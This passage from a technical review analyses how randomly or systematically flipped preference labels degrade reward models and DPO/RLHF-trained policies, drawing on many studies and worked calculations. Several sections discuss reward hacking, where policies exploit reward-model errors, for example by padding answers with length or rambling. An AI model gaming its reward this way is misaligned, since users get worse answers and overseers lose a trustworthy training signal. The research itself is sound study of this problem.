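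However, it would lose most of the gap between the two scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which falls here from 2.20 to 0.66. The last column below shows how many times more labels are needed to be as certain about a close pair as with unflipped labels. This multiple grows as $1/(1-2p)^2$ because flips shrink the lead over 50% by the factor $1-2p$, while random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels.

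| Flip rate | Chance that a label favors the better answer | Score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Flips increase the number of labels needed even more for clear pairs. At $q = 0.9$, the majority of three unflipped labels picks the better answer 97% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, it takes about 30 labels to reach the same accuracy.

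Flips also make large and small advantages harder to tell apart. At a 30% flip rate, even the best answer can't win more than 70% of its labels, so the score gap implied by the labels never exceeds 0.85. If three answers have true scores of 0, 2 and 4, the labels after flipping imply a gap of 0.63 between neighbors. Two such gaps add up to 1.26, but the labels imply a gap of only 0.81 between the first and last answers. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the reward model can only approximate them. The order stays the same in this example, but the policy learns from score differences that are smaller and distorted.

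The last column matters in practice because real datasets are finite. For close pairs, flipping 30% of the labels leaves about as much information as a random 16% of the original data. This loss may do little harm if the dataset is redundant. Shen and colleagues found that reward models reach 95% of their full-data accuracy with only 10 to 25% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, but need at least half of those in SafeRLHF. Yet flips hurt accuracy more on HH-RLHF with three of the four models, the opposite of what this difference in redundancy would predict. Part of the explanation may be that the formula assumes a learner that averages its labels perfectly, while a neural network with billions of parameters can also memorize individual wrong labels.

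### Lower confidence and better calibration

Roughly as the formula implies, the probabilities that the reward models gave to the preferred answers clustered around 0.5 as the flip rate rose. This happened faster after training on HH-RLHF and LMSYS than on the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues take this as a hint that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier from the start. Similarity between the answers may also explain it. The same paper shows that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are often very similar, and careful annotators will disagree about similar answers without anyone making a mistake.

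A more surprising result concerns calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|,$$

where $n$ is the total number of predictions. Applied naively to preference pairs, this goes wrong. If one records only the probability given to the preferred answer, every prediction above 50% is correct by definition, and a model could be calibrated only by being certain. Shen and colleagues therefore entered each pair twice, once in either order.

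For reward models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, calibration error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% flips. The noise seems to have improved calibration, but probably only because the models were overconfident before. Suppose a model's average confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 67%, a gap of 18 points. If flips reduce its confidence to 72% and its accuracy to 63%, the gap halves even though the model has become less accurate. Shen and colleagues themselves point out that a trivial predictor that always gives the average label has no calibration error. Flipping 30% of the labels would also worsen the calibration of a model that was well calibrated at the start, since it would learn to give 66% confidence on pairs where 90% of annotators agree.

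### Tests on newer models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both accuracy and the size of the score gap. Wu trained two models on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF with 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels swapped, and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) five times in each condition and Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) three times.

DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were swapped, stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped, and fell to chance at 50%. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner. Wu estimates that it had halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, and suggests that Gemma's larger capacity made it more robust.

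The first figure agrees well with the formula above. For an ideal learner, the gap halves at 25% flips if the pair is very close, at 19% if $q$ is 0.9, and at 8% if $q$ is 0.99. Gemma's 32.6% is higher than the formula allows for any mixture of pairs. Perhaps Gemma, trained for a single pass over the data, had not reached the full gap that the clean labels would justify, so the flips had a smaller gap to reduce. The estimate also depends heavily on the fitted curve, because there was no condition between 30% and 50%. The two models differ in design as well as size, so this is weak evidence that bigger reward models tolerate more noise.

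A reward model's choices can also change considerably while its accuracy stays stable. At 10% swaps, DeBERTa chose a different answer from the cleanly trained version on 11.3% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may not be due to the swaps, since two clean training runs would also differ on some pairs. At 30% swaps, the choice changed on 20.4% of pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 over the same range, so a crude preference for long answers partly replaced the lost signal.

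Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, are language models that write an assessment before they give a score. *PaTaRM* (2025) compares one of these with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench. The ordinary model's best accuracy declined steadily as more labels were flipped and fell to chance at 50%. The generative model did slightly better with 10 to 20% of labels flipped than with none, and at 50% its accuracy dropped at first and then recovered.

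The paper attributes the improvement to mild noise breaking up superficial shortcuts. That conflicts with Wu's finding that reliance on length grew with noise, and an improvement in one model on one benchmark could be due to chance. The recovery at 50% needs a different explanation, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about which answer is better. Any ability the model had must have come from its earlier training, which the paper acknowledges in part. The comparison also uses each model's best result during training. To know when to stop, a developer would need a clean test set, which someone with noisy labels may not have.

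*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a milder kind of noise. It drew its labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels disagreed with the true scores. These errors fall mostly on pairs with close scores, so they do less harm than flipping a third of the labels at random. The mathematical trend that the paper predicts for noiseless labels still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed before this noise averages out, as expected from the table above.

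Label flips that depend on the example can also do more damage than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters*, flipping 30% of the labels reduced DPO's accuracy to 58.5% when the flips were random and to 54.3% when they depended on the length of the answers. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the error rate vary from one example to the next, and an uncorrected reward model predicted the clean test labels of one dataset less accurately than a constant guess would.

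### Labels with degrees

Many annotators now also record how much better an answer is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on such labels from HelpSteer2, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). If $s$ is the gap between two answers' scores, their model gives a label $z$ of at most $k$ the probability

$$P(z \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s),$$

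where the thresholds $\zeta_k$ divide the possible gaps into seven zones. Training learns the thresholds together with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how large a gap counts as "much better".

Afsharrad and colleagues then corrupted the labels for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in two ways. Shift noise moves a label one step up or down with equal probability, and random relabeling replaces it with any of the seven values. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtler differences between answers.

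| Labels corrupted | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Shifting every label by one step made no clear difference. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned thresholds, which they believe absorb systematic biases, but the shifts went up as often as down, so they weren't a systematic bias. A simpler explanation is that a one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but can never reverse a preference. Because the remaining preferences kept their direction, an ordinary reward model might have done just as well. The experiment shows that annotators needn't agree exactly on what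 "slightly better" means, but it provides little evidence about how well a reward model tolerates wrong choices.

Random relabeling reverses fewer preferences than the percentages suggest. A random value agrees with the original preference in three cases out of seven, reverses it in three, and is a tie in one, so relabeling half of the data reverses only about 21% of the preferences. Relabeling a share $r$ leaves as much signal as flipping $r/2$, so the 75% row corresponds to a flip rate of 37.5%. At that level the model kept 65% of its gain over chance on RewardBench and 63% on RM-Bench, roughly what DPO kept at 30% flips. Ordinal labels may help a little, but the datasets and models differ too much to be sure.

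At 25% relabeling, accuracy matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this result as matching the baseline. Although the shifted results vary by almost as much as the RewardBench drop, the steady decline in the next rows makes a real loss likely.

### The original labels are not clean either

Injected flips add to the errors already in a dataset, and HH-RLHF may have had many. Wu had 50 Prolific participants judge pairs from its test set, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu also describes the dataset's own 63% figure as agreement between researchers and annotators, which supports the less flattering of the two readings given earlier. If Wu's participants and the original annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate, 56.1% agreement would imply an error rate of about 33%. Randomly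 flipping 30% of the labels would then raise the share of wrong labels to 43%. Much of the disagreement is surely taste rather than error, but the original labels were still well short of perfect.

Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected the ratings in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets that looked most robust, and that the corrected ratings favor a different answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. It is unclear whether the version that Shen and colleagues used still had it.

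Label-flipping experiments are still informative when some of the original labels are wrong. If a share $e$ of the labels was already wrong at random, flipping a share $p$ leaves a signal proportional to $(1-2e)(1-2p)$, so flipping 30% removes 60% of the remaining signal whatever $e$ was. But the experiments measure only the effect of further errors, not the harm the original errors had already done. Correcting the original labels might still considerably improve a reward model that tolerates extra noise.

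The test labels contain errors as well. If a share $e$ of them is wrong at random, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ will appear to have an accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If 16% of test labels are wrong, a measured fall in accuracy from 70% to 55% corresponds to a true fall from about 79% to 57%, or 22 points instead of 15. The share of the gain over chance that survives is the same for measured and true accuracy, which is another reason to prefer it to a share of the peak. This correction fails if the annotators of the training and test pairs shared a bad habit, such as choosing the longer answer without reading it, because a reward model that learns the habit then scores higher on the test.

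## What do flipped labels do to the model trained on them?

Flipped labels can worsen a policy's answers, which are what users see, while its reward model's accuracy still looks good. Flipping 30% of the labels does little harm by some measures but removes most of the gains from training by others.

### A curve from 5% to 50% noise

Gao and colleagues made the most complete measurements. They trained T5-Large, an older open model with 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and to continue dialogues from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. After SFT, T5-Large wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. Their 11-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the winner of each pair. The researchers corrupted a known share of these choices, then trained T5-Large on them with DPO. They used the gold model again to measure how often T5-Large's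 new answers beat those it gave before DPO.

The researchers tried three kinds of noise. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise keeps the correct label with probability $\sigma((r_w - r_l)/T)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the gold scores of the better and the worse answer, and a higher temperature $T$ produces more errors. Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each score before the scores are compared. Stochastic and Gaussian noise therefore mostly affect pairs with close scores. The researchers tuned each kind to error rates from 5% to 50%, in steps of five percentage points, and repeated each experiment five to ten times.

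The win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply:

| Noise rate | Effect on the win rate |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Ten more points of noise cost less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Ten more points of noise can cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Still above one half, so training still helps |
| 50% | Below one half, so training does harm |

The three kinds of noise did about equal harm when applied at the same rate. This is a little surprising, because confusing two nearly equal answers should matter less than confusing a good answer with a bad one. But with so few runs per setting, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

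At $T = 1$, stochastic noise is the Bradley-Terry model applied to the gold scores. On summaries, a temperature of 0.9 gave 20% noise and 1.25 gave 25%. On dialogues, 0.75 gave 25% and 1.06 gave 30%. Annotators who chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts would therefore count as wrong on about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs. If the gold scores are realistic, the gentle part of the curve covers the variation to expect from ordinary annotators, and the steep part begins well beyond it.

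### Why the decline starts slowly

A small calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a curve of the same shape. Suppose that a prompt has only two answers, that the reference policy gives each half the time, and that every label favored the better one before a share $p$ was flipped. With enough data, DPO learns a gap in implicit reward of $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. By the formula for the best policy in the first section, the trained policy then prefers the better answer by a factor of

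$$\frac{\pi(\text{better})}{\pi(\text{worse})} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows how often the policy would give the better answer. Gao and colleagues mainly used $\beta = 0.5$.

| Flip rate | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | nearly 100% |
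| 40% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 45% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With $\beta = 0.5$, raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 10% lowers the result by about one point, while raising it from 40 to 50% lowers it by 19. The policy amplifies whatever majority remains in the labels, so the first flips have little effect, but near 50% there is almost no majority left to amplify. These figures are not win rates, and a real policy chooses among far more than two answers, so only the shape of the curve is comparable.

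The same calculation suggests why stronger regularization generally didn't help. Gao and colleagues raised $\beta$, which penalizes the policy more for moving away from the reference policy, and in some cases, such as random noise in the summaries, this lowered the win rate further. The penalty doesn't distinguish wrong labels from right ones, so it limits what the policy learns from both. In the table, a larger $\beta$ is worse at every flip rate between 0 and 50%. A larger $\beta$ could still help when data is scarce by stopping the policy from memorizing individual wrong labels, but any such benefit was too small to show in these experiments.

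The researchers also tried more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each training step to discourage memorizing. Higher dropout rates significantly lowered performance.

### Removing pairs with close scores

Filtering worked better, at least for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the gap between two gold scores into a confidence between 50% and 100%, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. At a threshold of 80%, they discarded more than half of the data, yet the win rate rose significantly for stochastic and Gaussian noise, at every noise rate and on both tasks.

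In the summaries with 20% stochastic noise, two answers with equal scores get the wrong label half the time. The error rate is about 18% at a score gap of 1.39, which corresponds to the 80% threshold, and about 1% at a gap of 4. The filter therefore removes the pairs with the most errors. Filtering didn't help against random flips, which are equally common at every gap, because it shrinks the dataset without changing their share. At a threshold of 99%, so little data remained that performance suffered with every kind of noise.

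The experiment shows that fewer, cleaner labels can be better than more labels with errors, but it probably overstates what a developer could achieve. The filter used the gold scores, and anyone who had those could relabel the data and remove all the noise. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the gaps with a reward model trained on the noisy labels.

### Flipping labels about safety

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test with outside judges. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which the label marks the safer of two answers, after flipping 0 to 30% of the labels at random. The win rate here is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the answer marked as safer in the dataset. Two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, also checked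 the model's answers to 798 prompts, and the table gives the share they classified as unsafe. The last two columns are for the paper's proposed training method.

| Labels flipped | DPO, win rate | DPO, unsafe (MD-Judge) | DPO, unsafe (Nemotron) | CompassDPO, win rate | CompassDPO, unsafe (MD-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40.2% | 73.3% | 26.9% | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| 0% | 44.2% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 59.9% | 13.0% |
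| 10% | 45.1% | 60.8% | 17.4% | 58.2% | 17.0% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 66.3% | 23.9% | 56.5% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 69.1% | 25.2% | 55.1% | 22.1% |

Flipping 30% of the labels erased 60% of plain DPO's gain in win rate. The drop was only 2.4 points, but clean labels had raised the win rate by only four. As measured by MD-Judge, training on unflipped labels reduced unsafe answers by 16 points, while training with 30% of labels flipped reduced them by only four, a loss of about three quarters of the benefit. Nemotron's figures imply a similar loss.

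With so few test prompts, the small improvements when 10% of labels are flipped are probably due to chance, but the rise in unsafe answers from 57% to 69% is too large for chance to explain.

CompassDPO limits the influence of pairs whose labels conflict with what the policy has learned, or whose loss is unusually high. With 30% of the labels flipped, it kept about three quarters of its gain in win rate and still beat plain DPO trained without flips. But it led plain DPO by almost 16 points before Liu and colleagues flipped any labels. Errors in the original labels might account for some of that lead, but the new loss may also just train this model more effectively.

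Plain DPO also had unusually little effect on Pythia. With the original labels, the same training raised the win rate of Llama-3.2-3B, a newer model of similar size, from 45% to 74%. Flipped labels could erase a much larger gain in that model, but the paper tested them only on Pythia, which dates from 2023.

### What theory predicts

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) explain mathematically why the same flip rate does more harm in some cases than in others. Their analysis covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively.

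They treat the model's internal representation of a prompt as a point on a sphere. Prompts that call for one answer cluster around one direction, and prompts that call for the other cluster around a second. A concentration parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, $N$ is the number of training pairs, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the directions are far enough apart and training stops after a limited number of steps, the policy almost always learns to order new pairs correctly as long as the flip rate $\epsilon$ satisfies

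$$\epsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

The share of new pairs it gets wrong is then at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. With enough pairs, the tolerable flip rate gets arbitrarily close to 50%. The theorem doesn't fix the constants, so it can't say whether 30% is safe for a particular dataset, but it does show what the answer depends on. Quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the required distance from 50%. Loosening the clusters from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 1/8$ makes that distance almost six times as large. For poorly separated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, the same factor that governed reward models in the previous section.

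Im and Li tested the prediction on statements that Anthropic had collected to probe models' attitudes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between the two clusters was 18.3 for statements about making acausal trades (deals between agents who cannot communicate) and 5.1 for statements about removing safety precautions. They flipped from 0 to 50% of the labels in each set and averaged ten runs. Accuracy on the acausal trade statements fell little until the flip rate was high, while accuracy on the safety statements soon began to fall almost linearly.

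Separation depends on the model as well as the data. For the statements about safety precautions, the distance was 3.3 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in an instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model. The instruction-tuned model was also the most robust to flipped labels, while the smaller model was the least robust.

Im and Li suggest that developers measure separation before training and, if it is poor, use a noise-resistant method. This seems sensible, but the evidence comes from an easy task. The theorem covers single-token answers (a token is a word or part of one), and the experiments measure whether the policy orders two given answers correctly. A policy that passes this test could still write worse long answers after training on flipped labels. The analysis also covers only training on a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't apply to RLHF, where the policy keeps producing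 new answers.

### When the policy searches for errors

In RLHF, if the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy is likely to learn to produce it. At first, the true quality of the policy's answers rises with the reward model's score. Later, the score may keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

The simplest way to search is best-of-$n$ sampling, where the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Suppose that true quality and reward scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The reward model then orders a random pair correctly with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$, and the best of 16 answers is on average $1.77\rho$ standard deviations better than a random answer. If label noise reduces the reward model's accuracy on pairs from 70% to 65%, this gain drops by nearly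 a quarter, from 1.04 to 0.80 standard deviations. Under these assumptions, sampling more answers never lowers average quality. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors are especially large on the unusual answers that turn up in a large sample.

Flipped labels seem to make such errors more common. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, noticed the effect while building a cheap substitute for human annotators. A single GPT-4 prompt produced labels that agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). But these labels lacked the inconsistency of human ones, and experiments with them could give qualitatively different results from experiments with people, especially about over-optimization.

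Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of their labels at random to imitate people who contradict themselves. This noisier simulator reproduced the over-optimization that occurs with human feedback. If each flip is independent, an otherwise consistent simulated annotator that labels a pair twice will give the same label both times in 62.5% of cases, not far below the 68% measured for ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. For evaluation, Dubois and colleagues left out the random flips because uniform noise doesn't change which model ranks higher.

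In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared reward models trained on labels with and without 25% flips. The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on pairs from 46,000 prompts. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. The researchers optimized against the reward models with best-of-$n$ sampling, using up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. With best-of-$n$, they found over-optimization hard to observe without flips but easy to see with 25% flips.

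They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree about that much. This treats the disagreement rate as an error rate, as with the MT-Bench figures in the first section. Under the simple model from that section, 75% agreement implies an error rate of only about 15%, so their experiment simulates a fairly unreliable group of annotators.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) follows the same design, again with 0 or 25% flips, and varies the number of training examples between 10,000 and 80,000. Reward hacking was more pronounced when the reward model was trained on flipped labels or on less data. This fits the idea that noisy labels act partly like a smaller dataset, since at 25% flips a reward model needs about four times as many labels to reach the same confidence about a close pair.

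Policies that search in this way may also exploit length. Wu found that reward models rely more on length as more labels are flipped. With half of the labels flipped, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward reached 0.39. A policy trained against such a reward model can raise its score by writing more. In an example from Coste and colleagues, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then repeated for several sentences that the airport was a major hub.

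### Several reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues tried to prevent over-optimization with ensembles. They trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the part that outputs the score. They then combined the five scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ in three ways: by taking the average, by taking the lowest score, and by subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

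$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_5),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An answer that exploits one model's mistake will usually get a lower score from the other four. The average dilutes the mistake but still rewards the answer for it. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement removes most of the incentive.

The results agreed with this reasoning. With 25% flips and best-of-$n$ sampling, taking the average still led to over-optimization, while taking the lowest score or applying the penalty did not. The benefits persisted at 35% flips. With PPO, preventing over-optimization also required a small penalty (0.01) for moving away from the starting policy. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

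This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' experiments, where regularization failed but the policy learned only from a fixed set of pairs. In PPO, the policy can drift towards answers where the reward model is least reliable, and the penalty limits that drift.

In experiments by Coste and colleagues, ensembles helped, but their win rates were not clearly higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. With the disagreement penalty, the ensemble's choice beat the single model's on 57.2% of prompts without flips and 58.2% with 25% flips, a difference no larger than the margins of error. In PPO the figures were 60.2% and 63.0%, with even wider margins. For the 44-million-parameter models, Coste and colleagues also report that best-of-$n$ performance improved by about 30% without flips and 75% with them, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero.

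A policy can also score well with an ensemble and still be wrong. In the Seattle example, the policies trained with the lowest score and with the disagreement penalty avoided the rambling, and Coste and colleagues count their answers as strong. But the airport is about 14 miles south of downtown, and one policy put it 43 miles from the city while the other put it 70 miles east.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model, rather than averaging their scores. The reward models are trained from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings and data order. Networks that share a starting point usually stay similar enough for this to work. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one reward model, while an ensemble of five takes five times as much.

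Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the models' parameters also protects against wrong labels. Each model memorizes wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the parameters weakens what was memorized and preserves the general patterns that all the models learned. Averaging their scores doesn't have this effect, because if every model has memorized the same wrong label, the average reflects it too. They conclude that ensembles that average scores don't improve robustness to label noise. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Coste and colleagues' result, because averaged scores also did worst in their best-of-$n$ test with flipped labels, and penalizing disagreement could still help.

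In Ramé and colleagues' summarization experiments, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. This result comes from the ordinary training labels, so it reflects the method's overall benefit rather than its resistance to flipped labels specifically.

Later researchers have tried to get an ensemble's conservative reward estimates from a single model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, which the researchers subtract from the reward during PPO. They report that the uncertainty estimate responds to corrupted data and that the policy stayed stable over long training runs. This is promising for noisy labels, but a direct test would have to compare policies trained with and without flipped labels.

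### Why studies disagree about 30% noise

Shen and colleagues considered reward models robust at flip rates that removed most of Pythia's safety gain. Both results can be correct, because Shen and colleagues measured accuracy, while the policy learns from the gap between scores, which flips shrink at much lower rates than they reduce accuracy. In the DPO calculation above, flipping 30% of labels never changes which answer scores higher, so accuracy would stay perfect, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the policy gives the worse answer 16% of the time.

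A reward model's quality on held-out pairs can also poorly predict what happens after a long search. Of five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on unflipped labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimization, but some with lower losses did.

Win rates can also understate the damage, because they depend on the opponent. Gao and colleagues compared each policy with its own earlier version, which is easy to beat. Suppose a policy trained on clean labels beats that version 90% of the time and one trained on noisy labels beats it 70% of the time. The noisy policy still looks successful, but by the Bradley-Terry formula it would lose to the clean one on 79% of prompts. Comparing the two directly would show the effect of the noise much more clearly.

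The results also depend on the judge. MD-Judge rated 57% of the answers from Pythia trained on unflipped labels as unsafe, while Nemotron rated only 19% of that model's answers as unsafe. In Gao and colleagues' study, the gold model that supplied the labels also judged the answers, so a policy that learns to exploit the gold model's mistakes scores higher for doing so. Such a judge might miss errors like the false distances to Seattle's airport.

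The experiments also differ in how much noise the data contains before any labels are flipped. Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF for their tests because they take 25 to 30% of its labels to be wrong already. If a quarter are wrong, flipping 30% of all the labels at random raises the total to 40%. In an experiment with a gold model, the labels start out correct, so the same flipping makes only 30% wrong. Gao and colleagues' curve is gentle at 30% and starts to get steep at 40%.

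Finally, the effect of wrong labels may depend on what the model could do before training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests this with reinforcement learning on questions that have a definite answer, not with preference pairs. The researchers replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong one for a chosen share of 2,048 training prompts. Some Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all of the answers were wrong, while Llama models learned to give the wrong answers they were rewarded for and did worse on new questions. The Qwen models may have had the necessary skills from earlier training, so even badly corrupted rewards could bring them out.

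Model size could matter for the same reason, but there is little evidence. The policies in the preference experiments by Gao, Coste, Dubois, Liu, Im and their colleagues had between 770 million and 8 billion parameters, and no one seems to have published a test of training one of today's largest assistants on deliberately flipped preferences.

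## Do real annotators' mistakes behave like random flips?

Most of the experiments so far flipped labels at random, but annotators' mistakes usually have causes. Someone may pick the longer answer without checking it, trust a confident tone, give up on a difficult question or simply not know the subject. The evidence suggests that many such mistakes are not spread evenly across the data, so the results of the last two sections may not apply to them directly. Some fall on pairs where the answers are about equally good, and these tend to do less harm than random flips. Others recur whenever a particular feature appears, and a model learns them as if they were preferences.

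### The same noise rate, two different results

Suppose two hypothetical teams label the same pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 80% of the pairs and the shorter one in 20%. The first team reads both answers but mislabels a random 20% of pairs. The second team always picks the longer answer, so it also gets 20% of its labels wrong. The ideal reward model in the table has unlimited labels and learns the majority preference in them.

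| | Random slips | Always the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20% | 20% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 68% | 100% |
| Majority of 5 annotators is wrong | 6% of pairs | 20% of pairs |
| Majority of 25 annotators is wrong | 0.04% of pairs | 20% of pairs |
| True accuracy of an ideal reward model | 100% | 80% |
| Its accuracy on the same team's test labels | 80% | 100% |

Collecting more labels removes the first team's random errors but repeats the second team's shared ones. The second team also scores misleadingly higher on the usual checks, because its members agree perfectly and the reward model matches all their test labels. Experiments with random flips cover only the first team's kind of error.

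The second team's errors can also become more common during RLHF. The 20% figure describes only the pairs the annotators saw, but once the policy learns that length raises its score, it can pad any answer, including a wrong one.

Few real annotators are this extreme, but Wu and Aji's crowd workers leaned the same way even when the longer answer contained major errors.

### Error rates that vary from example to example

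Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, state the problem formally and propose a training method called SelectiveRM. They work with single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs. For a prompt and answer $x$ with the observed label $r$ and the true label $r^*$, the error rate is

$$\rho(x) = P(r \neq r^* \mid x).$$

Noise of this kind is called instance-dependent, and random flips are the special case in which $\rho(x)$ is the same for every example. The expected training loss then splits into a clean and a noisy part:

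$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-\rho(x))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}(x)\big].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss against the true label, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ is the loss against the wrong one. Pan and colleagues conclude that ordinary training forces a reward model to fit the wrong labels, because lowering the total loss means lowering both parts.

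That claim is too strong for examples with a low error rate $\rho(x)$. With the usual logistic loss, the total loss is lowest when the model gives the true label a probability of $1-\rho(x)$. If $\rho(x)$ is 20%, this probability is 80%, so the model is less confident but still right. If $\rho(x)$ is 70%, the probability is only 30%, and the model remains wrong however much data it is trained on. The damage therefore depends heavily on how many examples have an error rate above one half. When the average error rate is 20%, the share of such examples can be anywhere from zero to almost 40%.

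Estimating $\rho(x)$ from labels alone is difficult. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that annotators first form a true preference and that something, such as a distraction, then flips the label with a probability that varies from pair to pair.

Suppose 70% of labels favor the longer answer. This could mean that 70% of people prefer it and no labels are wrong, that 90% prefer it and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, or that 30% prefer it and every label is flipped. All three explanations fit the labels equally well, so a method needs further assumptions to choose between them.

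Xu and colleagues assume that the flip probability depends on a few features of the pair: the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and how far apart the model's implicit rewards are. These features stay the same when the two answers swap places. The method can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes when the answers are long or differ greatly in length. It can't directly represent a habit of picking the longer answer, because that habit produces an error only when the shorter answer is better, and the features don't record which answer is longer.

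### How noisy are public datasets?

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels a model's predictions contradict.

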